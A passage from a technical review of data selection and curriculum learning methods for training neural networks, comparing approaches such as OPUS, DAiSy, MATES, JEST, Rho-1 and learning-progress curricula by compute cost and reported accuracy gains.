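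η (P ∇L_V) · ∇ℓ(x),

where ∇L_V is the gradient on the target set. This is the dot product of gradients from the previous section, with the addition of P. It stands for the optimiser's rescaling, since optimisers such as AdamW take larger steps for some parameters than for others.

The rescaling can change which document scores higher. Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0) and document B has (−1, 3). Without rescaling, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the optimiser takes steps three times as large for the second parameter, A still scores 2 but B scores 7.

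Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, use a score of this kind and subtract a penalty for documents that push the model in the same direction as those already selected. To save computation, they compress the gradients before comparing them. They report that OPUS adds only 4.7 per cent to training computation. In their tests, it beat random selection by 2.2 percentage points on average across ten benchmarks and cut computation eightfold for one model.

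Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, measured a much larger overhead than 4.7 per cent when they ran OPUS themselves. A training step took 4.4 times as long as an ordinary one when OPUS chose among fixed-length sequences, and 7.3 times as long when it chose among whole documents. Some of the difference may come from their implementation. But by their description, OPUS runs a forward and a backward pass on the first 512 tokens of each candidate. With two candidates for each training sequence of 2,048 tokens, those passes alone would add about half a training step, so the 4.7 per cent figure probably excludes them.

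Scoring more candidates soon stops being worth the compute. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) proved that if the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the extra reduction in target loss per step is about c·σ, where c depends only on the share of candidates that training keeps. Keeping the best half gives c = 0.80, the best quarter 1.27 and the best tenth 1.75. Going from two candidates per example kept to ten takes five times as much scoring for about twice the gain, and the gain per candidate scored is largest with exactly two.

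### Predicting influence with a small model

MATES, a method that Yu, Das and Xiong introduced in 2024, trains a small network to predict impact. At intervals, it takes a copy of the main model, trains the copy for one step on a single *probe* document, and measures how much this lowers the loss on a reference set:

influence(x) = L_V(before the step on x) − L_V(after the step on x).

MATES repeats this for thousands of probe documents, then fine-tunes a BERT model to predict any document's influence from its text. This predictor scores the candidates for the next stretch of training. The version Fan and Jaggi tested used 80,000 probes the first time and 20,000 each time after that, and kept a fifth of the candidate text. A full run took 2.3 to 2.7 times as long as training in random order, and the probes, the predictor and the scoring accounted for more than half of that time.

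Their own method, DAiSy, needs no separate probes. The backward pass of ordinary training already involves the gradient of every document in the batch, so DAiSy computes the alignment of each with the target gradient along the way. It then fits a linear function to these scores and uses it to rank new candidates:

s(x) = w · φ(x).

Here φ(x) is an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that summarises the document's content. DAiSy updates the weights w every ten steps to keep the ranking current as the model learns. Scoring a candidate takes only one dot product, so DAiSy can consider 64 times as much text as it trains on.

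This adds about 5.6 per cent to the computation needed for training. In practice, a 124-million-parameter model took 17 per cent longer to train with four times as many candidates as it needed, and 51 per cent longer with 64 times as many. For a 720-million-parameter model, the increases were 6 and 12 per cent.

These figures leave out the embeddings, which a separate network computes once for the whole corpus. By a rough estimate, embedding a document takes up to a fifth as much computation as training the smaller model on it, so embedding four candidates would add up to four-fifths of the computation of training on one document. The share is much smaller for a large model, and later runs can reuse the embeddings.

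### Choosing a whole batch together

JEST, short for joint example selection, is for models that learn to match pictures with captions. Such a model has to pick out the right caption from all those in the batch, so the loss on one pair depends on the others. A photograph of a terrier, for instance, teaches more when the other captions also describe dogs. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, therefore applied the RHO-LOSS subtraction to a whole batch B:

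s(B) = ℓ(B; current model) − ℓ(B; reference model).

The reference model was trained on a smaller, carefully filtered dataset. Comparing every possible batch is infeasible, so JEST builds each batch in 16 portions of 2,048 pairs. It draws the first portion using each pair's individual score. Before drawing each later portion, it rescores the remaining candidates given the pairs already in the batch, then samples them with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their new scores.

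When JEST keeps a fifth of the candidates, a training step takes four times as much computation as an ordinary one, or 2.3 times if the reference model's outputs are already stored. JEST matched the final performance of random training on 3 billion examples after 2 billion, 1 billion or 0.67 billion, depending on whether it kept a half, a fifth or a tenth of the candidates. With stored outputs, those runs used as much computation as ordinary training on about 2.7, 2.3 and 2.7 billion examples. Keeping a fifth or a tenth therefore cut the number of training examples at least threefold but saved at most 22 per cent of the computation, and this figure leaves out the computation spent on the reference model.

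Evans and colleagues saved much more compute by scoring the pictures at low resolution. To make those scores reliable, they also used low resolution for half of each training batch, which reduced the compute needed for training itself. A step of this version, Flexi-JEST, takes only 10 per cent more compute than an ordinary one.

The table compares models of the same size. The "++" versions use a reference model trained on a larger filtered dataset of about 700 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy measures image recognition without training on ImageNet's labels, and the COCO score averages accuracy at finding the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption.

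| Training | Examples | Computation | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4 billion | 10% | 73.6 | 52.5 |
| Random order (SigLIP) | 40 billion | 100% | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23% | 76.9 | 61.8 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11% | 75.8 | 59.6 |

With almost the same amount of computation, Flexi-JEST++ beat the shorter random run by 2 points on ImageNet and 7 on COCO. Low-resolution training explains part of this lead, but in a separate test Flexi-JEST also beat random order when both used the same mixture of resolutions and the same amount of computation. The tenfold saving over SigLIP sounds more dramatic because random training has diminishing returns, and ten times as much of it added only three to four points.

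The figures do not include the computation used to train the reference model. If that model trained on 3 billion examples, it would add about 7.5 percentage points to the computation column, and Flexi-JEST++ would still need less than a fifth of SigLIP's total computation.

### Choosing tokens instead of documents

Rho-1, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same subtraction to single tokens. It scores the token x_i by

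L(x_i; current model) − L(x_i; reference model),

and trains only on the tokens with the highest scores. This suits text better than choosing whole documents does. Rho-1 can leave the easy tokens out of the loss and still use them as context for the hard ones.

Rho-1's token selection does not shorten a training step, because the forward and backward passes still run through the whole document. A reference model of the same size adds another forward pass, which is a third of a training step, unless its losses are already stored. With that extra pass, Rho-1 saves compute only if it cuts the number of steps by more than a quarter, a much easier target than RHO-LOSS's. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) cites Rho-1 as evidence that filtering tokens with little compute can make pretraining more efficient. However, Rho-1's reference model is trained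 on high-quality text, so the selection steers training towards that kind of text as well as away from familiar tokens.

### Scoring once with a small model

Scoring data with a model takes the least compute when a small model does all of it before the large model starts training. Fan and Jaggi's irreducible curriculum (2023) ranks documents by how much a proxy model's loss on them fell during the proxy's training. They called the extra compute negligible compared with that of RHO-LOSS, which is true when the proxy is tiny or is reused for many runs.

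This was not true of their own experiment. The proxy was two thirds the size of the main model and trained for as many steps, so training it took about two thirds of the main run's computation. Scoring the documents with one early and three late versions of the proxy took at least another 88 per cent of the main run's computation. Including this work, the curriculum used about 2.5 times the computation of random order and lowered perplexity by at most 1.6 per cent.

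Selection takes up a smaller share of the total compute when the model being trained is large. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) uses the standard estimate that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. A proxy model with a hundredth of the parameters therefore adds 1 per cent if it trains on the same text. The paper's method saves more compute by calculating exact quality scores for only a small sample, then training a separate scorer to extend them to the rest of the corpus.

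Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, worked out how small the scoring model has to be for fine-tuning. They looked for the selection S from a pool D that gives the best performance under a total budget K:

cost of training on S + cost of scoring all of D ≤ K.

They then fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ranking texts by the words they share with the target takes almost no compute, and comparing embeddings takes little. Perplexity takes one forward pass per text, and gradients take the equivalent of three forward passes. Scoring the pool by the model's own gradients therefore takes as much compute as training on the entire pool for one epoch, so selecting texts this way cannot save compute compared with that single epoch.

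The methods that use more compute often chose better data, but they were almost never the best use of a given compute budget. The team estimates that selection by perplexity saves compute overall only when the model being trained is about five times as large as the model that scores the data, and selection by gradients only when it is ten times as large.

Scoring takes more computation relative to training when the selection is a smaller share of the pool. By the compute estimates in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), using a model to score a pool of P samples takes P/(6D) times as much computation as then training it for two epochs on D of them. If 10,000 samples are selected from 200,000, scoring takes 3.3 times as much computation as training.

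### Recent tests at equal compute

Two tests from late 2026 found little benefit in fine-tuning from selection scores that take a lot of compute. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) adds selection time to training time for a pool of 50,000 samples. LESS, a well-known gradient method, took 70.6 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and reached a utility score of 0.548. Training on the whole pool gave the same score in 29.2 GPU-hours. Drawing 1,000 samples at random from within fixed groups gave 0.666 in 0.6 GPU-hours. The paper's own method, which first works out a good mixture of subject areas, reached 0.694 in 16.6 GPU-hours.

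*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares random selection with five difficulty scores. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best, even though the comparison ignored the cost of computing the scores. With most methods, training on half of the data nearly matched training on all of it, so the datasets contained many redundant examples, but the difficulty scores were no better than chance at identifying them.

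For pretraining, Fan and colleagues tested gradient alignment with five optimisers, on models with 124 and 720 million parameters. They scored two candidates for each one they trained on, and their target set came from five question-answering benchmarks. After the same number of training steps, selection with AdamW lowered the loss on held-out benchmark questions from 3.361 to 3.241 for the smaller model and from 2.995 to 2.891 for the larger one. Lion and a version of Muon gained little from selection, or did slightly worse with it, at one of the two sizes.

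The result reversed when the team counted every token the model had processed, including the rejected ones. Selection fell behind ordinary training in both loss and accuracy with all five optimisers. If the team measured the selective runs halfway through their learning-rate schedules, this comparison is somewhat too harsh on selection. The gap was smaller for the larger model.

Fan and Jaggi compared several methods by GPU-hours, using the same kind of target set. Each full run trained a 124-million-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens. "Similarity" ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the target set's average embedding, without using the model being trained. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text of the kind the models trained on.

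| Method | GPU-hours for a full run | Target loss, full run | Target loss after 28.8 GPU-hours | Web-text loss, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 28.8 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 2.89 |
| OPUS | about 209 | – | 3.63 | – |
| MATES | 67 to 77 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 2.89 |
| Similarity, 4 times the text | 32.8 | 3.32 | – | 3.00 |
| DAiSy, 4 times the text | 33.7 | 3.30 | – | 3.00 |
| DAiSy, 64 times the text | 43.4 | 3.04 | – | 3.28 |

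OPUS and MATES did worse than random order with the same number of GPU-hours, but this is partly because they were measured before their runs had finished. When random order finished, at 28.8 hours, OPUS had completed only 15 per cent of its steps, so its learning rate was apparently still close to the peak. MATES had completed a little over a third. The comparison would have been fairer if both methods had used schedules that ended at 28.8 hours.

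DAiSy still saves compute after its extra running time is counted. With four times as much candidate text, it matched the final target loss of random order after training on 7.6 times fewer tokens. Even with a generous allowance for computing the embeddings, it used less than a third of the compute. However, each method was run only once, and the team was testing its own method.

### Learning faster or learning something else

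DAiSy lowered the model's loss on the benchmark questions but raised its loss on ordinary web text, as the last column of the table shows. With four times as much candidate text, the loss on web text was 0.11 higher than with random order, which means a perplexity 12 per cent higher. With 64 times as much, the loss was 0.39 higher and the perplexity 48 per cent higher. The model had specialised, mainly by training on more scientific and academic text.

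Fan and Jaggi tested selection without specialisation by using a target set of ordinary web text that covered the same topics as the training data. This is the closest test of whether selection helps a language model learn its own training distribution faster, and it showed no gain. DAiSy's loss on web text ended 0.01 to 0.03 higher than with random order, and its benchmark scores were about the same.

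Evans and colleagues saw the same pattern with pictures and captions. JEST improved average performance by 2.7 points when the reference model had trained on strictly filtered data, but by only 0.3 points when that data was filtered about as loosely as the training set. Most of the gain therefore came from the reference model's better training data.

A developer may well want such specialisation, but could often get it more simply. The similarity ranking in the table uses fixed scores that don't change as the model learns, yet it achieved 90 per cent of DAiSy's improvement at the same selection rate. Training in random order on FineWeb-Edu, an existing filtered collection of educational web pages, also lowered the target loss to 3.28. DAiSy reached a lower loss only when it chose from at least 16 times as much text as it used, with the best FineWeb-Edu pages as its target set.

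Tracking the model's progress mattered more when data was scarce. Fan and Jaggi restricted the training data to 10 billion tokens, so training in random order used each document 3.4 times on average. The similarity ranking kept selecting the same few relevant documents until the model overfitted, and the model never recovered. Models trained with the slowest-changing versions of DAiSy also overfitted, but those versions later moved on to new documents. The best version gave most weight to recent scores and used about 43 per cent of the documents at least once. Its model reached the lowest loss on the benchmark questions without overfitting.

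## Can a curriculum be made to skip what the model has mastered?

A curriculum can skip mastered examples if it repeatedly measures what the model has learnt. Designs that do this have often beaten random order, but most work much like loss-based or impact-based selection. The papers that introduced them did not compare them with all of these alternatives at equal total compute: a plain easy-to-hard curriculum, both kinds of selection, and random order.

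### Self-paced learning

Measuring the model's current loss is not enough to remove mastered examples. Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced self-paced learning in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010). Their method gives each example i a switch v_i, which is 1 if training uses the example and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses the parameters w and the switches together to minimise

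r(w) + Σ_i v_i f_i(w) − (1/K) Σ_i v_i,

where f_i(w) is the loss on example i, r(w) is a penalty on large parameters and K controls how strict the selection is. Switching an example on adds f_i(w) to this total and subtracts 1/K. For fixed parameters, the best choice is therefore v_i = 1 if f_i(w) < 1/K, and v_i = 0 if the loss is higher.

The algorithm alternates between updating the switches and updating the parameters. After each round, Kumar and colleagues divided K by 1.3, which raised the threshold 1/K by 30 per cent, and they continued until every example was in use.

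With the ten images from the first section, a starting threshold of 0.75 and losses held fixed, the first round admits E, B, H, D, G and J. Image A enters in round 2, F in round 3, C in round 6 and the mislabelled I in round 7. Image E, with a loss of 0.05, stays in throughout. In practice, training on E would lower its loss further. An example can leave only if its loss rises above the threshold, as it may when the model forgets it, so the rule never drops an example the model has mastered.

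Kumar and colleagues designed self-paced learning to avoid poor local minima, not to save computation. They tested it on models with hidden variables, such as the position of a car in a photograph labelled only "car", against an older algorithm that uses all the examples in every round. One task was to recognise DNA sequences that bind to a protein. For four of the five proteins, the two methods' test errors differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. For the fifth, the error was 30.8 per cent with self-paced learning and 35.4 per cent with the older algorithm, which had got stuck in a poor local minimum. Self-paced learning took 1,287 seconds on average, and the older algorithm took 824.

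The reasoning in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* suggests that this preference for low losses helps when most examples with a high current loss are noisy. Choosing examples with high losses is likely to work better if current loss is unrelated to the loss under the best model.

### Sampling by learning progress

A model's performance changes little on material it has mastered or material it cannot learn, so the rate of change can identify both. Learning-progress curricula therefore train most on the material where performance is changing fastest. They usually work with groups of similar examples, called tasks, because progress on a single example is hard to measure reliably.

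Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, give several versions. In the simplest, r is the change in a task's score since the model last trained on it, and a running average Q tracks these changes:

new Q = αr + (1 − α) · old Q.

The chance of choosing a task is then proportional to exp(|Q|/τ), where τ controls how strongly the choice favours the fastest-changing task. The absolute value matters because a falling score means the model is forgetting the task and needs to practise it again.

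Suppose a network is learning to add numbers with one, five or nine digits, with α = 0.5 and τ = 0.05. It has mastered the one-digit sums and can't yet do any nine-digit ones. Training on five-digit sums then raises its accuracy on them from 30 to 50 per cent, so r = 0.2 and Q rises from 0.04 to 0.12. Later, the algorithm happens to choose one-digit sums, on which accuracy has dropped from 99 to 85 per cent.

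| Task | Chance at the start | Chance after five-digit accuracy rises | Chance after one-digit accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 24% | 8% | 25% |
| Five digits | 53% | 85% | 69% |
| Nine digits | 24% | 8% | 6% |

The algorithm samples mastered tasks less often but never stops sampling them, so it can detect when the model forgets one. Once the model has mastered every task, all the changes in performance are near zero and sampling becomes uniform again.

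On nine-digit addition, the best versions of the learning-progress curriculum led to faster learning than both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. When the two numbers could differ in length, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent to navigate mazes in Minecraft. Training only on the hardest maze produced no progress, and uniform sampling was slow. The learning-progress curriculum did about as well as a hand-made five-stage one, and its main advantage there was that nobody had to choose when to move on. Each result came from only three runs.

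Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, measured progress by *prediction gain*, the drop in loss on a batch after one training step on that same batch. This measure also rewards noise, because a step can lower the loss on a noisy batch without teaching the model anything general. For a small step with learning rate η, the expected gain is approximately

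η‖average gradient‖² + η · (variance of the gradient).

The first term is real progress on the task, and the second comes from differences between batches. Measuring the loss on another batch from the same task removes the second term on average. Measuring it on a batch from the target task instead makes the method select whole tasks by their impact on the target task.

Graves and colleagues tried all of these signals. In one experiment, a network had to copy a string of random bits a given number of times. The 169 tasks differed in string length and number of repeats. With ordinary training, the network learnt the hardest task somewhat faster when tasks were chosen by prediction gain, or by the versions that used a second batch or the target task, than when they were sampled uniformly. Choosing tasks by the size of their gradients, as loss-based selection does with examples, was much worse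 than uniform sampling. Choosing them by how quickly the network grew more complex was about twice as fast as uniform sampling, but it needed a different training method.

On 20 kinds of artificial question-answering problems, prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling, and the second-batch version had a smaller advantage. The other signals matched uniform sampling or did worse. Graves and colleagues did not include an easy-to-hard curriculum in the comparison. They measured time by the amount of input the network had trained on, which leaves out the extra forward pass that prediction gain requires.

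"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" (Graves et al., 2017) called uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark" and suggested that the tasks with the fastest progress dominate the gradient even when all tasks are sampled equally. Mastered tasks would then waste computation but have little effect on what the network learns, which is consistent with mastered examples having small gradients.

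### Requiring the easier tasks first

A curriculum that chooses tasks by learning progress can still spend most of the training on the wrong ones. Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, trained an agent on three tasks in a simple grid world: opening a locked door, picking up a box behind one, and doing the same when a ball blocks the door. At first the agent made no progress on any task, so it spent 66 per cent of its training on the two harder ones, which it couldn't yet learn. After about 500,000 steps, it had learnt the first two tasks but still spent 90 per cent of its training on them, because its scores on them still changed slightly while it made no progress on the third.

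Willems and colleagues instead define a *mastering rate* M, which runs from 0 for a task's worst average result to 1 for its best. Someone must also specify which tasks should come before which. In a simplified form, each task then receives attention in proportion to

(lowest M among its prerequisites)^6 × (1 − M) × (1 − lowest M among the tasks directly after it).

If a task has no prerequisite or no successor, the corresponding factor is 1. Suppose tasks A, B and C form a sequence and have mastering rates of 0.95, 0.3 and 0. The formula gives A 6 per cent of the attention, B 94 per cent and C almost none. The algorithm then shifts some attention to neighbouring tasks, so the shares become about 20, 76 and 4 per cent. This keeps the easy-to-hard order while greatly reducing the time spent on mastered tasks.

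In a harder series of grid worlds, the learning-progress agents had a median reward near zero on the last three tasks after 10 million steps. With the mastering rate, at least three quarters of the agents scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps. The mastering-rate method also needed far fewer examples to learn nine-digit addition, but it used batches of 128 or 64 examples, whereas the learning-progress method used 1,024. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same number of examples, which may explain part of that gain. Willems and colleagues did not compare their method with uniform sampling or a plain easy-to-hard curriculum.

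### Returning to images that are still hard

Zhou, Wang and Bilmes (2020), in *Curriculum Learning by Dynamic Instance Hardness*, apply a similar idea to single images. They measure an image's hardness in one of three ways: its loss, the change in its loss, or whether the prediction has flipped between right and wrong. Each time training uses the image, its score becomes

new score = γ · (latest hardness) + (1 − γ) · (old score).

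The network first trains on all the images for five epochs. After that, it samples images with high scores, which are the ones it keeps forgetting, more often than those it remembers well, and the number it trains on gradually shrinks to a fifth of the dataset. The method needs no extra forward passes, because it updates an image's score only when it trains on that image. Scores can therefore be out of date, but random sampling gives even low-scoring images some chance of an update.

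The table gives test accuracy in per cent on six of the 11 datasets. It shows the version based on loss changes that Zhou and colleagues considered the best overall.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 96.18 | 79.64 | 75.04 | 83.56 | 74.71 | 78.73 |
| Self-paced learning | 93.55 | 80.25 | 73.23 | 81.36 | 68.95 | 77.61 |
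| Dynamic hardness | 96.40 | 81.42 | 75.62 | 84.75 | 79.72 | 81.48 |

Self-paced learning did worse than random order on 10 of the 11 datasets. The five versions of dynamic hardness beat random order in 54 of 55 comparisons, so the gains don't come from picking the version that happened to do best. All methods ran for the same number of epochs, but dynamic hardness trained on fewer images because it used a shrinking subset.

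However, Zhou and colleagues' main comparison lacked a control that shrank the training set at the same rate but chose the images at random. M S and colleagues found that this kind of random dropping can raise accuracy by itself. The comparison also lacked loss-based selection, as a NeurIPS reviewer (2020) pointed out. Zhou and colleagues added more baselines in their reply, and the reviewer was satisfied that their method still did better. Another reviewer thought the supplementary results showed some sensitivity to noise, although the paper describes the method as robust to wrong labels.

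The missing comparison matters because the method is very close to loss-based selection. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives 95 per cent of the weight to the latest measurement. If that measurement is the loss, the score is nearly the same as the stored loss that Loshchilov and Hutter used to rank examples in 2015. Setting γ to 0.9 or 0.8 gave almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, so giving earlier measurements more weight doesn't seem to have mattered much.

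A later method by the same team, in *Curriculum Learning by Optimizing Learning Dynamics* (2021), selects examples with a large loss that the model is nevertheless learning quickly. The speed criterion should help exclude noisy examples, whose loss is large but falls slowly.

### Dividing difficulty by utility

When a pretrained language model starts on new material, many of the easiest texts contain only what it already knows. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, therefore sort training texts by

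difficulty / utility,

from the lowest score to the highest. They represent the model's existing knowledge and the target material as two clouds of points, where each point summarises a text. Difficulty is how far learning a text would shift the first cloud, and utility is how much closer that shift would bring it to the second.

For example, a familiar text might have a difficulty of 0.05 and a utility of 0.01, giving a score of 5. A new and useful text with a difficulty of 0.3 and a utility of 0.2 scores 1.5, so it comes earlier even though it is harder. A noisy text with a difficulty of 0.8 and a utility of 0.02 scores 40 and comes near the end. Training draws texts at random from a growing part of this ranking and never repeats one. It eventually uses them all, so the method postpones familiar texts but doesn't skip them.

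In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters continued training on 20 billion tokens of text, mostly about mathematics. The plain easy-to-hard curriculum sorted the texts by perplexity.

| Order | Steps to reach the same held-out loss | Final held-out loss | Average score on three maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 1.4267 | 31.7 |
| Easy to hard | 2,600 | 1.4302 | 32.3 |
| Difficulty divided by utility | 2,000 | 1.4262 | 33.6 |

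The new curriculum was a third faster than random order partway through training, but its advantage in loss had almost disappeared by the end. Most of its overall lead over easy-to-hard order on the three maths tests came from one test. Easy-to-hard order was slower than random order at first, which fits the view that it wasted early steps on what the model already knew.

Calculating the new method's scores took about 6 GPU-hours, roughly 1 per cent of the training budget, whereas sorting by perplexity took 576. The experiment compares the new method with random and easy-to-hard order on the same data, but not with loss-based or impact-based selection.

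### Problems just above the model's level

Inamdar and colleagues leave out mastered examples before training begins. They use only transitional problems, which all models at or above a certain level solve and all weaker models fail. This also leaves out problems that no model solves, which may be too hard or have wrong answers.

A model at level i then trains on the problems of level i + 1, followed by those of level i + 2, and so on. When the series consisted of successive stages of one model's training, 2,092 of 6,500 school maths problems qualified. Reinforcement learning of language models often uses a similar filter based on pass rates.

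The most direct test of the idea used Maia-2, a chess model that can play at different human skill levels. Starting from each skill level, Inamdar and colleagues trained the model on puzzles from a single level, then tested it on puzzles one level above its starting point. Training on puzzles from that next level almost always worked better than training on easier or harder ones. But those puzzles came from the same level as the test puzzles, so their similarity may explain some of the advantage.

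Most of the maths runs lasted only 10 to 15 steps. In one setting with the smallest model, easy-to-hard training on transitional problems only matched random sampling from the full dataset. For a larger model, collecting the series of training stages took 25 minutes and one curriculum run took 8. Including collection, the first curriculum run therefore took about four times as long as a random-order run, although later runs could reuse the levels.

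### The comparisons so far

The table lists which alternatives each main experiment included. "Easy to hard" means a separate curriculum of that kind.

| Method | Random order | Easy to hard | Loss or gradient size | Impact on held-out loss | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress: addition and mazes | yes | yes | no | no | training steps |
| Learning progress: copying bits | yes | no | yes | yes | input trained on |
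| Mastering rate | no | no | no | no | examples or steps |
| Dynamic hardness | yes | self-paced | no | no | epochs |
| Difficulty divided by utility | yes | yes | no | no | tokens |
| Transitional problems | yes | yes | no | no | training steps |

The bit-copying experiment comes closest to comparing a curriculum with both kinds of selection, but it involved selecting among tasks and had no fixed easy-to-hard order.

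*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) also reports running time. Its curriculum matched or beat the alternatives at different points in training. Choosing tasks in random order was efficient in both steps and running time, though unstable in one of the two environments. Always favouring easy tasks worked well in one environment and poorly in the other, while favouring hard ones failed in both.

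*Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) compares a curriculum with a selection method, both using the same gradient-based estimate of each example's influence. The curriculum weighted all 5,148 motion-planning scenarios equally at first, then gradually gave more weight to the high-scoring ones. It worked better than training only on the top-scoring 20 per cent, which led the model to overfit. This is evidence against permanently discarding most of a small dataset. A method that selected examples again at each step could have brought the other scenarios back.

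### When is a curriculum really a selection method?

A curriculum that drops mastered examples does not meet Bengio and colleagues' original definition, which does not allow any example's weight to fall during training. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a curriculum, which orders the data, and selection, which chooses the part of it to use. *How Important is Importance Sampling for Deep Budgeted Training?* (2021) notes that a curriculum ends up using all the examples, while importance sampling favours the hardest ones at every stage.

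By these standards, dynamic hardness is a selection method, and dividing difficulty by utility gives a true curriculum because it changes only the order. Training on transitional problems combines the two, because it selects problems and their order also mattered. The problems selected are those that a stronger model can solve and the current one can't, much as RHO-LOSS selects points with a low loss under one model and a high loss under another. Mindermann and colleagues describe their target points as learnable and "not yet learnt", almost the same words that Willems and colleagues use for tasks.

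A curriculum can still supply information about prerequisites that a step-by-step selection rule lacks. Graves and colleagues noted that measuring progress on a difficult target task makes little sense early on, when the model cannot yet improve on it. In the parity experiment of Cornacchia and Mossel, the easy inputs showed a benefit only after the easy stage ended, so a rule that chose examples by their immediate effect on held-out error would have had no basis for choosing them.

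## Does data order matter when a language model sees each text once?

Data order has a modest effect on language models that see each text once, and the effect depends heavily on the learning rate. Easy-to-hard order often speeds up early training, but this advantage usually narrows by the end and seems to shrink in larger models. Developers mostly put the best text late in training instead, which works if the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from that text. Neither gain seems to come from avoiding redundant text.

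### When, not how often

Language-model developers usually have more text than they have the computing power to train on, so their models see each text once. Unlike a cumulative curriculum, a single pass uses the same computation per token on every document, and the order affects only when the model sees each one.

Data order can still matter when a model sees each text once. A model that has already learnt basic grammar may learn more from a difficult article than an untrained one would, and later training may overwrite part of what it learnt. The learning rate also changes during most runs, so the same article can change the model far more in the middle of training than at the end.

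### Easy-to-hard order over 10 billion tokens

Zhang and colleagues ran the most extensive study of easy-to-hard pretraining, with more than 200 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In their simplest design, each run trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text, sorted from start to finish by one of six difficulty scores. Five of the six sorted runs had higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks than a run in random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. The run sorted by perplexity got worse towards the end, probably because text with very high perplexity is often noisy.

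The researchers also tried dividing the text into ten difficulty groups and shuffling within each group. In an "interleaved" version, the model went from easy to hard ten times, on 1 billion new tokens each time. The table shows some of the best results.

| Difficulty score | Design | Reduction in steps needed to match random order |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | fully sorted | 17.9% |
| Length in tokens | fully sorted | 27.5% |
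| Lexical diversity | ten groups | 31.7% |
| Compression ratio | ten groups | 39.5% |
| Compression ratio | interleaved | 41.7% |
| Fertility | ten groups | 45.3% (to reach 99.5% of random order's best score) |

The paper reports these as savings of 18 to 45 per cent. The largest is somewhat overstated, because random order also reached 99.5 per cent of its best score before it reached that best. Accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a small lead in accuracy can also look like a large saving in steps. Other combinations did no better than random order, including most of the interleaved ones.

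The benchmarks were hard for such small models. One of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored 19 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 18 per cent on OpenBookQA, where guessing would give about 25, and 49 per cent on WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50. These three tests probably added more noise than information to the average. However, Zhang and colleagues trained six of their best settings three times each, and the advantage remained on average.

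Their most durable gain came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. They trained a model on 10 billion tokens sorted by lexical diversity, then on 10 billion new tokens in random order. Its best score was 2.6 per cent higher than a model trained in random order throughout, or 3.5 per cent higher if the second phase started from the curriculum's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). When they extended the best-checkpoint version to 100 billion tokens, the advantage was still about 3.1 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 per cent from a similar warm-up.

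Each difficulty score took less than half an hour to compute on one large CPU-only machine, whereas training the model took about 84 GPU-hours.

The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 0.0002, whereas developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Their results therefore don't show whether a curriculum would help a model trained in the usual way.

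### Longer runs and smaller datasets

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters for much longer, on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They cut the text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and sorted the same pieces in three ways: by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of verbs. For the largest model, they compared only the verb-based order with random order.

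After 10 to 60 billion tokens, all the orders gave similar results. Later in training, the loss of small models trained in random order started to rise again, while the sorted runs were more stable. Elgaar and Amiri link this to the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this layer has too little capacity for the task and can deteriorate late in training. They saw a sharp sign of this in models of up to 160 million parameters trained in random order. Random order also produced noisier gradients in models with 14 to 70 million parameters.

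The differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters and were also small at 1 billion. Large developers train far bigger models, which may not get this benefit.

Even in small models, sorting helped some abilities and harmed others. The verb-based order raised accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. In one small model, reversing the verb-based order removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting mattered.

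Sorting also changed which subjects the model saw at each stage. In the frequency order, much of the code came early, medical abstracts peaked near the middle and many of the general web pages came late. Any effect could therefore come from the order of subjects rather than difficulty.

The frequency order also began with rare words, the reverse of Bengio and colleagues' vocabulary curriculum. In the Pile, text with rare words tended to have a *lower* loss. Code, for example, contains many unusual words but is often repetitive and easy to predict.

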